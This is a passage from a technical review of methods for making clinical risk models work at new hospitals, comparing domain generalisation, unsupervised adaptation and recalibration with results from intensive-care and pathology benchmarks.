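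A low score at a new hospital can also mislead, because the patients there may simply be hard to predict. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) tested for this. Models for predicting which children in hospital would need intensive care had done very well across many hospitals, but did much worse at one new site. Models built at that site with the same method and inputs did very well, so the patients there were not unusually hard to predict. The likely cause of the drop is that admission to intensive care depends on local beds, staffing and protocols.

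A model trained on the target's own data is therefore the better benchmark, but it may rely on local patterns that don't hold elsewhere, and it can be weak when there are few local patients. In the Amsterdam database, which had only 764 stays with sepsis, a locally trained model scored 0.753 and a model trained on Amsterdam plus three other databases scored 0.808, so it helps to report results for both kinds of model.

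### An early test on US regions and chest X-rays

An earlier benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, compared pooled training with GroupDRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL, MLDG, RVP and IGA. RVP penalises the standard deviation of the hospital losses instead of their variance, and IGA aligns the gradients of different hospitals. They tried each method with ten random settings and repeated the whole procedure five times.

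The first task was to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data on 30,680 eICU patients. The training data came from the Midwest, West and Northeast, and the test data from 10,827 patients in the South. Pooled training scored 0.879 in the South, and a model trained on the South's own patients scored 0.852. This was a weak test of special training because pooling had caused no drop in performance for it to correct. Strengthening the penalties made predictions worse.

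Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a single model trained on pooled data from hospitals in the eICU database transferred well to other hospitals in the database, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data.

Zhang and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on 441,224 images from two US collections and tested them on 99,934 images from PadChest, the only collection from outside the US. Averaged over eight diagnostic labels, pooled training scored 0.862 and a model trained on PadChest scored 0.894, which left a gap for special methods to close. When tuned on the source collections, all seven special methods scored below pooled training, and the worst two fell to about 0.80. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 against 0.718 for pooled training, but that difference is smaller than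 the pooled score's standard deviation of 0.053 across the five repetitions.

Clear gains came only when the researchers planted a misleading input in the eICU data. In the strongest version, a new yes-or-no input matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but for only 10% in the South. The table shows what happened as they weakened the planted link, with all tuning on the training regions:

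| How often the planted input matched the outcome in training | Pooled training | Best special method |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Even after the largest gain, the model ranked patients worse than guessing, whereas pooled training without the planted input scored 0.879. In this test, tuning on data from hospitals somewhat closer to the target helped more than any of the algorithms. When Zhang and colleagues tuned on a separate group of hospitals where the planted input was pure noise, the score for pooled training rose from 0.305 to 0.678 with no special method.

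They also tested a shift that a hospital might plausibly encounter. They removed patients from the data so that men had a much higher death rate than women in the training regions and a much lower one in the South. Pooled training scored 0.766 and the special methods scored between 0.750 and 0.782, differences that are within random variation.

### Four databases from three countries

Rockenschaub and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, so it is also an earlier finding. It is the stronger test because its targets differed from its sources. They harmonised 334,812 stays from the Amsterdam database, the Swiss database HiRID, eICU and MIMIC. Their networks predicted death in intensive care after the first 24 hours, and predicted every hour whether kidney injury or sepsis would begin within six hours. The 52 inputs were mostly vital signs and laboratory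 results, with no drugs or diagnoses.

The worst loss was for kidney injury. A model trained in Amsterdam scored 0.885 there and 0.675 on eICU, a fall of 0.21. To see what pooling achieved, one can average their AUROCs over the four target databases, for the type of network they used in their main comparison:

| Training data | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single source | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
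| Best single source | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Three other databases, pooled | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The target itself | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Pooling roughly matched the best single source. It was better at all four targets for sepsis and worse at all four for kidney injury. Pooling is still useful because nobody knows in advance which single source will be best, and choosing the wrong one greatly reduced performance. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that pooling works because a varied training set is likely to include at least one hospital that resembles the new one. This would also explain why there was no gap in eICU, where every region contains many hospitals.

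The pooled models still needed local correction because they often predicted risks that were too high, even after recalibration on source patients.

The researchers then trained the same network with CORAL, VREx, MLDG, GroupDRO and Fishr, a method that makes the variance of the gradients similar across hospitals. They tuned all of them on source data only. These are the AUROCs for kidney injury, where the methods differed most:

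| Method | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| VREx | 0.802 | **0.754** | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Trained at the target | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.875 | 0.876 |

VREx raised the score on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, the largest improvement in the study, and closed half the gap to a locally trained model. On the other three databases, it lowered the score by 0.054, 0.148 and 0.089, which a test on HiRID alone would have missed. A developer without target data could not have known which of these results to expect.

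GroupDRO was the safest of the five methods. It was significantly better than pooled training in two of the 12 combinations of outcome and target, and never significantly worse. The threshold was a lenient p < 0.1, at which chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 12 tests. GroupDRO's best result was for predicting death on MIMIC, where AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.848.

The range of settings searched may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Rockenschaub and colleagues drew the penalty strength for CORAL, VREx and Fishr at random between 100 and 10,000. This range excluded very weak penalties, which make these methods almost the same as pooled training. Zhang and colleagues had found that weak penalties worked best on eICU. A wider search might have prevented VREx's worst losses, but mainly by making it almost the same as pooled training.

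### Anchor regression on nine databases

Each test used only three source databases, so the methods had few differences between hospitals to learn from. Londschien and colleagues used more databases in a study first released in July 2025 and revised in February 2026. It covers 400,000 patients in nine databases on three continents. The researchers tested a model on each of the six core databases after training it on the other five.

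They kept three further databases out of training because they expected these to be the most unusual. One covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records. Another covers patients with suspected infection at a hospital in Zigong, China. The third covers a Chinese children's hospital, where the typical level of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was a little over half that in the core databases.

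The main task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead. Compared with ordinary boosted trees, anchor boosting cut the mean squared error by about 1% on four targets (eICU, HiRID, the older part of MIMIC and the Chicago hospitals) and by about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version cut the error by 1% to 3% on three targets, including the children's hospital. For acute kidney injury, AUPRC improved by about 1% on some targets and 4% at the children's hospital. Results for lactate and circulatory failure were less consistent, with gains on only some of the targets.

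Londschien and colleagues call gains of 1% substantial because achieving them with local data alone can take many more patients. They trained models on growing samples of the target's own patients and noted how many patients it took to match each outside model. On several targets, matching the anchor model took about twice as many patients as matching the ordinary one. Once a model is fairly good, its accuracy improves slowly with more data, so even a small cut in error can require many additional patients. The children's hospital had the largest percentage improvement, at 3%, but this gain was equivalent to adding very few patients, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the outside models there.

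These figures are only possible gains, taken from the better parts of curves in which Londschien and colleagues plotted the error at each target against γ, the strength of the anchor penalty. A developer has to choose γ without seeing the curve, and leaving out one source database at a time tends to give a value that is too small for the unusual hospitals, where the method helps most. Minimising the worst error across the left-out databases, instead of the average, would better match the purpose of anchor regression. But databases differ in difficulty by far more than the anchor penalty can change, so the worst error mostly reflects which database is hardest to predict. The best γ also depends on the ordinary regularisation, so knowing the size of the shift would not be enough to choose it.

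There is also some doubt about why the method works. The penalty helped even when the researchers used diagnosis codes as the anchor, although staff usually assign these at the end of a stay, so they are not exogenous as the theory requires. It also helped when the anchor was individual patient identity. The researchers take these results as a sign that the method is robust, but they could equally mean that part of the benefit is general protection against overfitting, which has little to do with differences between hospitals.

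Still, this is the best result for special training on a large and varied collection of intensive care data. It comes from a comparison with the same models without the anchor penalty, so it does not show whether anchor regression would beat GroupDRO.

### Why some papers report much larger gains

Papers that introduce a new method tend to report larger gains. *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents SLDG, which sorts patients into clusters by diagnosis, treatment and other data and trains a separate classifier for each cluster. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents UdonCare, which groups patients using a standard hierarchy of diagnosis codes, then removes the part of the network's features that reflects the group.

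Both teams predicted readmission within 15 days in eICU, training on three US regions and testing on the Midwest. Their AUROCs were as follows:

| Method | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (pooled training) | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| MLDG | 0.525 | 0.543 |
| IRM | 0.538 | 0.583 |
| ManyDG (treats each patient as a separate domain) | 0.549 | 0.602 |
| SLDG | **0.623** | 0.595 |
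| UdonCare | not tested | **0.621** |
| Trained on the Midwest | 0.677 | 0.693 |

A gain of 0.11 is far more than GroupDRO or anchor regression achieved anywhere, but it seems to be mostly due to a weak baseline. Pooled training had an AUROC of 0.51 in the Midwest, which is close to guessing. For death, the other outcome that Wu and colleagues tested in eICU, pooled training already scored 0.803, compared with 0.824 for SLDG and 0.839 for a model trained on the Midwest. SLDG's gain of 0.021 there is much closer to the better results in the independent benchmarks.

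The data split may explain why the baseline was so poor. Wu and colleagues picked the Midwest because it had the largest performance gap in a pilot study. That is a reasonable way to find a hard case, but it provides weak evidence about a typical hospital. The recorded readmission rate was 10% in the Midwest, 11% in the South, 17% in the Northeast and 29% in the West. Because of its high rate, the West supplied more than half of the readmissions in the training data but only about a third of the admissions. A pooled model could lower its loss simply by recognising patients from the West, which would not help it make predictions in the Midwest. Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have different criteria for readmission. Neither team reports a comparison with pooled training that balances readmission rates across regions, which would have been useful.

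Tuning is harder to judge. Both teams used source patients to decide when to stop training, so they did not break the main rule. But Wu and colleagues list fixed settings and describe no search, whereas Zhang's and Rockenschaub's teams each tried ten random settings for every method. Hu and colleagues tried several values for two of UdonCare's own settings on MIMIC data and used the best ones in their main results, but they describe no similar search for the competing methods.

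The two columns of the table also rank the methods differently. ManyDG is far behind SLDG in the first and slightly ahead of it in the second. UdonCare's winning score of 0.621 is no higher than the 0.623 that Wu and colleagues reported for SLDG. Each team's own method came first, and the same method's score differed by up to 0.05 between teams, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. SLDG is also sensitive to its clustering step. When Wu and colleagues replaced that step with a simpler one that used the same number of clusters, SLDG's AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.553.

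The gains are probably real, however, because Hu and colleagues ran SLDG independently and it still beat the base model by 0.08. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding, from tests with planted inputs, that special training helps most when a misleading pattern has ruined the pooled model. The evidence does not support expecting a gain of 0.11 at a hospital where the pooled model already works fairly well.

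### Ordinary choices matter too

The choice of network may improve a model's performance at new hospitals more than a special training method does. In the four-database study, models trained on pooled data to predict kidney injury scored 0.856 in Amsterdam with a recurrent network, 0.883 with a convolutional network and 0.790 with a transformer. On eICU, the recurrent network scored 0.804 and the transformer 0.651. GroupDRO changed none of the kidney injury scores by more than 0.011.

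Simpler models may transfer more reliably to new hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compared models predicting death, length of stay and readmission across a European university hospital and the MIMIC database. Logistic regression and generalised additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input) transferred better than boosted trees and neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns. Two hospitals are too few to show that this holds generally, and a complex model trained on dozens of hospitals would be less likely to overfit to any one of them.

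The choice of source hospitals also matters. Rockenschaub and colleagues advise developers to spend significant time assembling training data that resembles the hospitals where they expect to use the model. Adding data from elsewhere does not always help a hospital that already has plenty. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on MIMIC alone with models trained on MIMIC and several other databases. For predicting severe deterioration within 24 hours on MIMIC, the best AUROC was 0.973 with MIMIC alone and 0.961 with all the databases.

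## What can be done with the new hospital's records but no outcomes?

Records without outcomes cannot show whether the link between findings and outcome has changed, so every method of unsupervised domain adaptation must assume something about that link. The methods differ in what they assume and in whether they need the source patients' records during the adjustment.

### Weighting source patients by resemblance

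If only the patient mix differs, developers can retrain the model with more weight on source patients who resemble the target's. This is importance weighting. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, give the standard formula:

average loss at the target = average over source patients of w(x) × loss

Here w(x) is how common a record x is at the target, divided by how common it is at the source. Suppose 20% of source patients and 40% of target patients are over 80. Each source patient over 80 gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and everyone else gets 60/80 = 0.75. If the model's loss is 0.60 for patients over 80 and 0.30 for the rest, the unweighted source average is 0.36 and the weighted average is 0.42, which is the loss the target hospital would have.

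With dozens of inputs, developers can't count how common each record is at each hospital, so they usually train a second model to estimate the probability that a record came from the target hospital. If this model is trained on equal numbers of records from both hospitals, a source record with an estimated 80% probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method requires the source patients' records and outcomes together with the target's records.

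Weighting cannot help with kinds of patients missing from the source data. If the source hospital treats only adults, it has no records of children to weight more heavily. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the source and new patients or some further assumption. Very uneven weights also shrink the effective sample. If 10 of 1,000 source patients have a weight of 50 and the rest have 0.5, the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) gives an effective sample of only 39 patients. If the model already predicts the right risk for every kind of patient, weighting only adds noise.

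### Correcting for a different outcome rate

A second option assumes that the outcome is more or less common at the target, but that patients with the outcome look the same at both hospitals, as do patients without it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls this label shift. The correction then follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and

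corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of the outcome at the target / odds of the outcome at the source)

If the outcome rate falls from 10% to 5%, its odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so every patient's odds are multiplied by 9/19 = 0.474. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. Multiplying by 0.474 gives 0.203, and 0.203/1.203 is a risk of 16.9%. Other risks change as follows:

| Predicted risk | Corrected risk |
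|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 16.9% |
| 80% | 65.5% |

The correction subtracts 0.75 from every patient's log-odds, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that any error in the model's log-odds also stays the same size.

The hospital still needs its own outcome rate, which it can estimate from the model's predictions in two ways. The simpler one, black-box shift estimation, counts alerts. Suppose the model flagged 80% of patients with the outcome at the source and 10% of those without it. If it flags 13.5% of patients at the target, the outcome rate p must satisfy

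0.80 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.135

which gives p = 5%. Chance matters a lot here. With 1,000 target patients, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 10,000 patients the margin is about 1 point.

The other way, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the risks themselves:

1. Start with the source outcome rate.
2. Correct every target patient's risk to the current rate.
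3. Take the average corrected risk as the new rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

In the same example, a well-calibrated model that assigns one risk to flagged patients and another to unflagged ones gives estimates of 8.4%, 7.5% and 6.8% in the first three rounds, and eventually 5%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) recommends EM when the model is well calibrated at the source, and counting alerts when the model may be wrong in other ways. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), EM became less accurate as calibration worsened, but its estimate was still far closer to the true rate than the uncorrected estimate.

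Neither method needs patient records from the source hospital. That hospital supplies its model and outcome rate, plus the two alert rates if the new hospital will count alerts.

The correction is wrong when something other than the outcome rate has changed. Suppose fewer patients die at the target only because they are younger. A model that uses age already allows for this, so a predicted risk of 30% is still right, and cutting it to 16.9% would be a mistake. A measurement difference can even push the correction in the wrong direction. If the target's monitors read high and the model flags 15% of patients without the outcome instead of 10%, it will flag 18.25% of all patients when the true rate is 5%. The hospital would then estimate a rate of 11.8% from its alert count and raise a 30% risk to 34%, although the outcome had become half as common.

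The rate may also change more for some patients than for others. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) tests corrections on MIMIC patients, including some with chronic lung disease, using sex as the conditioning variable. In one test, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.51 with no correction, 0.58 with a standard correction and 0.70 with a method that accounts for sex.

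Hospitals may define the outcome differently. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), one tumour class could not occur under the target hospital's labelling standard. None of the tested estimation or detection procedures revealed this, so the information had to come from the hospital's documentation. A sepsis model could easily have the same problem, since hospitals may define sepsis differently.

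### What unlabelled records cannot reveal

A closer look at the records can prevent some mistakes of this kind. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse a model that flags a patient when one measurement is above a threshold. At the source, half the patients are ill. The measurement averages 2 in ill patients and −2 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the best threshold is 0.

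At the target, the overall average is 1. The hospital could move the threshold to 1 to match. This is right if every reading is 1 too high, but the average would also be 1 if 75% of patients were ill. The best threshold would then be slightly below 0, because illness is more common. The error rates below follow from their equations:

| | Every reading is 1 higher | 75% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
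| Keep the threshold at 0 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Move the threshold to 1 | 2.3% | 11.9% |

A histogram of the measurement would distinguish these two cases, unlike the average alone, because its peaks would move in the first case and change height in the second.

Adapting to a small group of patients can do more harm than good, even when every reading really has moved, because the average of their readings is noisy. In this example, moving the threshold helps only if the readings have moved by more than about 2.24/√n, where n is the number of patients. That is 0.45 for 25 patients and 0.22 for 100.

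Other differences cannot be detected from records without outcomes. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have a lactate test. At the first, 20% of tested patients and 5% of untested patients die. At the second, 12.5% of both groups die. Having the test is a strong warning sign at the first hospital and unrelated to death at the second. Because the records and the overall death rates look the same at both, collecting more records without outcomes would not reveal this difference.

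Jhawar and Wang prove a version of this for the choice of whether to adapt a model. They construct two settings with identical records. Adapting the model lowers its expected loss from 0.56 to 0.25 in the first setting but raises it from 0.21 to 0.53 in the second. Any rule that uses only the records must treat both settings alike, so if they are equally likely, its loss is on average at least 0.16 higher than that of the best choice in each setting.

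### Making the two hospitals' features look alike

Feature alignment is the most common approach with neural networks. As when developers apply CORAL between source hospitals, training minimises

prediction loss on source patients + λ × distance between source and target features

where λ sets the strength of the alignment. The distance needs no outcomes, so the target's patients can take part in training. The records of both hospitals must be available together.

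CORAL measures the distance with means and covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the similarity of pairs of patients:

squared MMD = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the average similarity between patients is 0.8 within each hospital and 0.3 between hospitals, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. It is zero if patients are as similar, on average, between hospitals as within them. Adversarial training, used in domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), adds a second network that predicts each patient's hospital from the features, and trains the featuriser to make those predictions less accurate.

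The theoretical case for alignment is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, state it for yes-or-no predictions. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of patients grows, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ*

In words, a model h's error rate at the target is at most the sum of three things:

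- ε_S(h) is its error rate at the source.
- ½ d measures how far apart the two hospitals' records are. For any two models of the same type, compare how often they disagree with each other at the source and at the target. The largest such difference, over all pairs of models, is ½ d.
- λ* is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model of this type can achieve. (It has nothing to do with the λ that sets the strength of alignment.)

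With a source error of 10%, a ½ d of 5% and a λ* of 3%, the target error is at most 18%. Developers can estimate the first two terms from source outcomes and unlabelled target records, and use alignment to try to reduce both, but they need target outcomes to estimate λ*. The bound covers only error rates, so calibration may still be poor.

Alignment can increase λ* while it reduces d. Zhao and colleagues show this with a single input. At the source, the input lies between −1 and 0, and patients above −0.5 have the outcome. At the target, it lies between 1 and 2, and patients below 1.5 have the outcome. The rule "between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every patient at both hospitals. If the featuriser adds 1 to the source values and subtracts 1 from the target values, both sets of features run evenly from 0 to 1. The alignment is then perfect, but the outcome occurs above 0.5 at the source and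 below 0.5 at the target. Any rule that is right for a source patient is wrong for the target patient with the same feature, so a model with no errors at the source would be wrong about every patient at the target.

In this example, half the patients at each hospital have the outcome, so the harm does not depend on a difference in outcome rates. When rates do differ, giving the features the same distribution at both hospitals makes some error unavoidable, because a yes-or-no model must then flag the same share of patients at both. With the intensive care death rates from the earlier four-database study, 15.8% in Amsterdam and 5.5% in eICU, the two hospitals' error rates must add up to at least 10.3 percentage points. A model that predicted survival for everyone would have errors adding up to only 21.3 points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit for all methods of this kind, and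 *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ.

These results concern perfect or near-perfect alignment. A moderate penalty might still remove differences between scanners without removing much information about the outcome, so experiments are needed to determine whether alignment helps.

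### Tests of alignment

An earlier experiment found no benefit. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on MIMIC-IV intensive care patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. The adaptation methods also used the later patients' records, without outcomes. Neither adaptation nor domain generalisation produced more robust models than ordinary training on the 2008 to 2016 data. However, the study compared different periods at one hospital, and some differences between hospitals may be easier to correct.

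More recent results are better, particularly in pathology, where laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *AdaptMIL* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen encoder, a large pretrained network whose parameters stay fixed, to convert each small patch of a tissue slide into a list of numbers. These numbers go into a much smaller model, made up of a projection layer that transforms them, an attention module that weights each patch, and a classifier.

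Aligning the whole small model in one stage often made it worse. The model reduced the distance between hospitals partly by changing which patches it relied on. In one test, the 50 most heavily weighted patches had 2.8 times their usual share of the attention. AdaptMIL prevents this by training in two stages:

1. Replace the attention module with a plain average of the patches, and train the projection layer and classifier with the alignment penalty.
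2. Freeze the projection layer, restore the attention module, and train it and the classifier on source slides alone.

The main test was to distinguish two types of lung cancer on 489 slides from six hospitals, with each hospital in turn as the source for each of the others. The table shows balanced accuracy with three different encoders:

| Training | UNI | CONCH-1.5 | H0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
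| Source slides only | 79.8% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| One-stage alignment, CORAL | 73.0% | 82.2% | 64.9% |
| One-stage alignment, MMD | 82.2% | 86.8% | 80.9% |
| AdaptMIL, MMD | **85.8%** | **88.4%** | **87.6%** |
| Trained at the target | 87.0% | 88.9% | 91.4% |

With two of the encoders, AdaptMIL closed more than 80% of the gap to a locally trained model. It did so with few slides, since each hospital had only 35 to 134 and about a third of the target hospital's slides were set aside for testing. Alignment also helped even though the share of patients with the more common cancer type ranged from 32% to 70% between hospitals, a difference that should, in theory, cause problems for alignment.

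Alignment accounts for only part of the gain. With the UNI encoder, two-stage training without an alignment penalty produced 1.6 of the 6.0 points. AdaptMIL matched or beat source-only training for 87% of hospital pairs with UNI, but for only 63% with CONCH-1.5, where the average gain was not statistically significant. One-stage alignment worked slightly better than AdaptMIL for predicting survival in kidney cancer. Vardi and colleagues trained each classification model on a single source hospital, so these tests do not show whether alignment would improve on pooled training with slides from several hospitals.

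For health records, Hu, Lu and colleagues combine MMD with a way of showing clinicians what the adaptation has changed. Their method, ExtraCare, reconstructs each patient's features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the patient with a few active numbers. The reconstruction is used to predict the outcome, and training pushes information about the patient's hospital group into what the reconstruction leaves out. The researchers can switch off one active number at a time to see which diagnosis codes it affects. One number, for example, mainly affected the predicted probabilities of anxiety and depression.

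In the ExtraCare experiments, models were trained on eICU hospitals in the South and Northeast and tested on those in the West and Midwest. For heart failure, AUROC was 0.845 without adaptation, 0.854 with DANN, 0.872 with ExtraCare's MMD alignment alone and 0.919 with the full ExtraCare method. A model trained on the target hospitals' own outcomes scored 0.925. In OCHIN, a network of US clinics, models trained on patients from before the end of 2021 and tested on later patients scored 0.914 without adaptation and 0.955 with ExtraCare.

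Closing over 90% of the gap in eICU without any target outcomes would be remarkable, but nobody outside the team has yet reproduced the result, whereas independent benchmarks have tested older methods. The eICU data included only the 9,408 patients with more than one visit, who may not resemble ordinary intensive care patients. The method also assumes that patients with the same record have the same expected outcome at every hospital, and we cannot test this with unlabelled records. Like AdaptMIL, it needs source and target records together during training.

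### Moving target patients onto source patients

Optimal transport leaves the source model unchanged and moves the target's patients instead. It finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another, where the cost is the distance each point has to travel. *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (2015) proposed the approach for images, and Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Transport-based transfer learning on Electronic Health Records*, adapted it to hospital records as OTTEHR. It uses no target outcomes and works as follows:

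1. Compress each admission's diagnosis codes, of which there are 700 to 900, into 50 numbers.
2. Fit a linear regression on the source admissions to predict length of stay.
3. Match the target admissions to the source admissions at the lowest total cost.
4. Move each target admission to the weighted average of its matches.
5. Apply the source regression to the moved admissions.

If a target patient is matched 75% to a source patient with a value of 2 and 25% to one with a value of 6, the target patient's value becomes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The source records have to be present because the new value is a weighted average of their values.

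Standard optimal transport has to match every source patient, which causes errors when outcome rates differ between hospitals. If 10% of source patients and 5% of target patients are ill, at least 5% of target patients are healthy but matched to ill source patients. OTTEHR uses an unbalanced version that can leave some patients partly unmatched, with a penalty for doing so, which should reduce this error.

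Li and colleagues compared OTTEHR with six other adaptation methods. Each run used 120 source admissions with known lengths of stay and 100 target admissions without them. Across different hospitals, insurance groups and databases, OTTEHR's median error was 9% to 54% lower than that of four of these methods. A fifth, transfer component analysis, did about as well as OTTEHR between hospitals. They list no unadapted model, so it is unclear how much a hospital would gain over using the source regression as it is.

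The error bound given by Li and colleagues suggests that the gain from transport may be limited. The bound adds up the source model's error, a transport term that depends on how far patients' records have to be moved, and a labelling term that measures how much the link between record and outcome differs between source and target. In the tests on insurance groups, actual errors had a correlation of 0.70 with the labelling term and only 0.16 with the transport term. The labelling term was also about 100 million times larger than the transport term. Differences that large cannot be real differences in length of stay, so they probably come in part from unstable regressions fitted to so few admissions. Li and colleagues conclude that transport suits these tasks because the transport term is small. But that leaves most of the bound in the labelling term, which transport cannot reduce and which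 nobody can estimate without some target outcomes or other knowledge of the target.

### Adapting with only the model

Source-free adaptation needs only the trained model and the new hospital's unlabelled records. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a chest X-ray case in which privacy rules prevent access to the source images. *Learning Compositional Transferability of Time Series for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls the source-free setting the most rigorous one for adaptation. Source-free adaptation does not guarantee privacy, because some techniques can reconstruct source records from the model, as *Black-Box Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Cross-Prompt Foundation Models* (2025) warns.

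Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use. The lightest form updates normalisation statistics. Many networks subtract a stored mean from each internal feature and divide by a stored standard deviation, both calculated from source patients. The target hospital can replace them with values from its own recent patients. This corrects for a monitor that reads high, but it has the same weakness as moving the threshold in Jhawar and Wang's example. If the mean has risen because more patients are ill, the update removes a real warning sign.

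A method called Tent also changes a few scale and shift parameters to make the model's predictions more certain, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. This is a doubtful goal for a clinical model because predictions at a new hospital are often too extreme already, and when an outcome is rare, a model can become more certain by giving nearly everyone a very low risk. Other methods treat the model's own confident predictions as outcomes, which can reinforce its mistakes.

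Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, tested eight existing methods and their own, AdaTTT, on intensive care records. The source data were 24,943 stays at one hospital, Site A. The targets were later patients at Site A, patients at another hospital, and a sample from MIMIC-IV. These are the AUROCs for the unadapted model, AdaTTT and three of the existing methods:

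| Method | Site A, later patients | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.753 |
| Tent | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.743 |
| SAR (Tent with unreliable patients filtered out) | 0.843 | 0.832 | 0.757 |
| CoTTA (learns from its own averaged predictions) | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.766 |
| AdaTTT | **0.850** | **0.841** | **0.772** |

At each of Sites A and B, seven of the eight existing methods made predictions worse. Five of the eight improved predictions on MIMIC-IV, where the unadapted model was weakest. A hospital without outcome data would not know whether a method had made its predictions better or worse.

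AdaTTT gives the network a second task, filling in values hidden from a patient's record, which needs no outcomes. For each new patient, it adjusts the featuriser in five small steps to do this task better, predicts the risk, and then restores the original parameters. It also pulls the patient's features towards four prototypes, which are typical feature patterns from the source patients. The hospital receives the prototypes with the model, so it needs no source records. However, the source developer must have trained the network with the second task from the start, so a hospital could not add AdaTTT to a model it had already bought.

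The gain was 0.019 on MIMIC-IV but only 0.003 at Site B, which had 141 patients with the outcome. Lu and Nemati's margins of error come from repeated runs on the same patients, so they do not show whether such a small gain would hold for new patients.

Restoring the parameters after each patient was important. When Lu and Nemati let the changes accumulate instead, the AUROC on MIMIC-IV rose to 0.803, then gradually fell as the model adapted to more patients. A hospital without outcomes would have no reliable way to tell when to stop adapting the model.

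## How much can be repaired by correcting only the model's output?

With a modest number of local patients whose outcomes it knows, a hospital can often correct risks that are too high, too low or too extreme. It usually can't make the model better at telling patients apart this way. The available updates form a ladder, with most steps estimating more numbers from the local data than the one before:

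| Update | Numbers to estimate | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 1 | Too many or too few alerts |
| New intercept | 1 | Risks too high or too low on average |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | Also risks that are too extreme or too modest |
| Isotonic regression | One per step of a staircase curve | Also bends in the link between predicted and actual risk |
| New coefficients | One per coefficient, plus the intercept | Also inputs that matter more or less than before |

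The last update goes beyond the output, because it changes the formula that produces the risk.

### Moving the alert threshold

Adjusting the threshold changes the risk level at which the model raises an alert, but not the predicted risks themselves. To catch 80% of cases, a hospital can rank 50 past local cases by score from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the 40th score. With only 50 cases, the 95% margin of error around that 80% is about 11 percentage points.

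Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested a ready-made model for diagnosing COVID-19 at four NHS hospital trusts. They used it unchanged, reset its threshold with local data, or fine-tuned it, and all three approaches performed well enough for clinical use.

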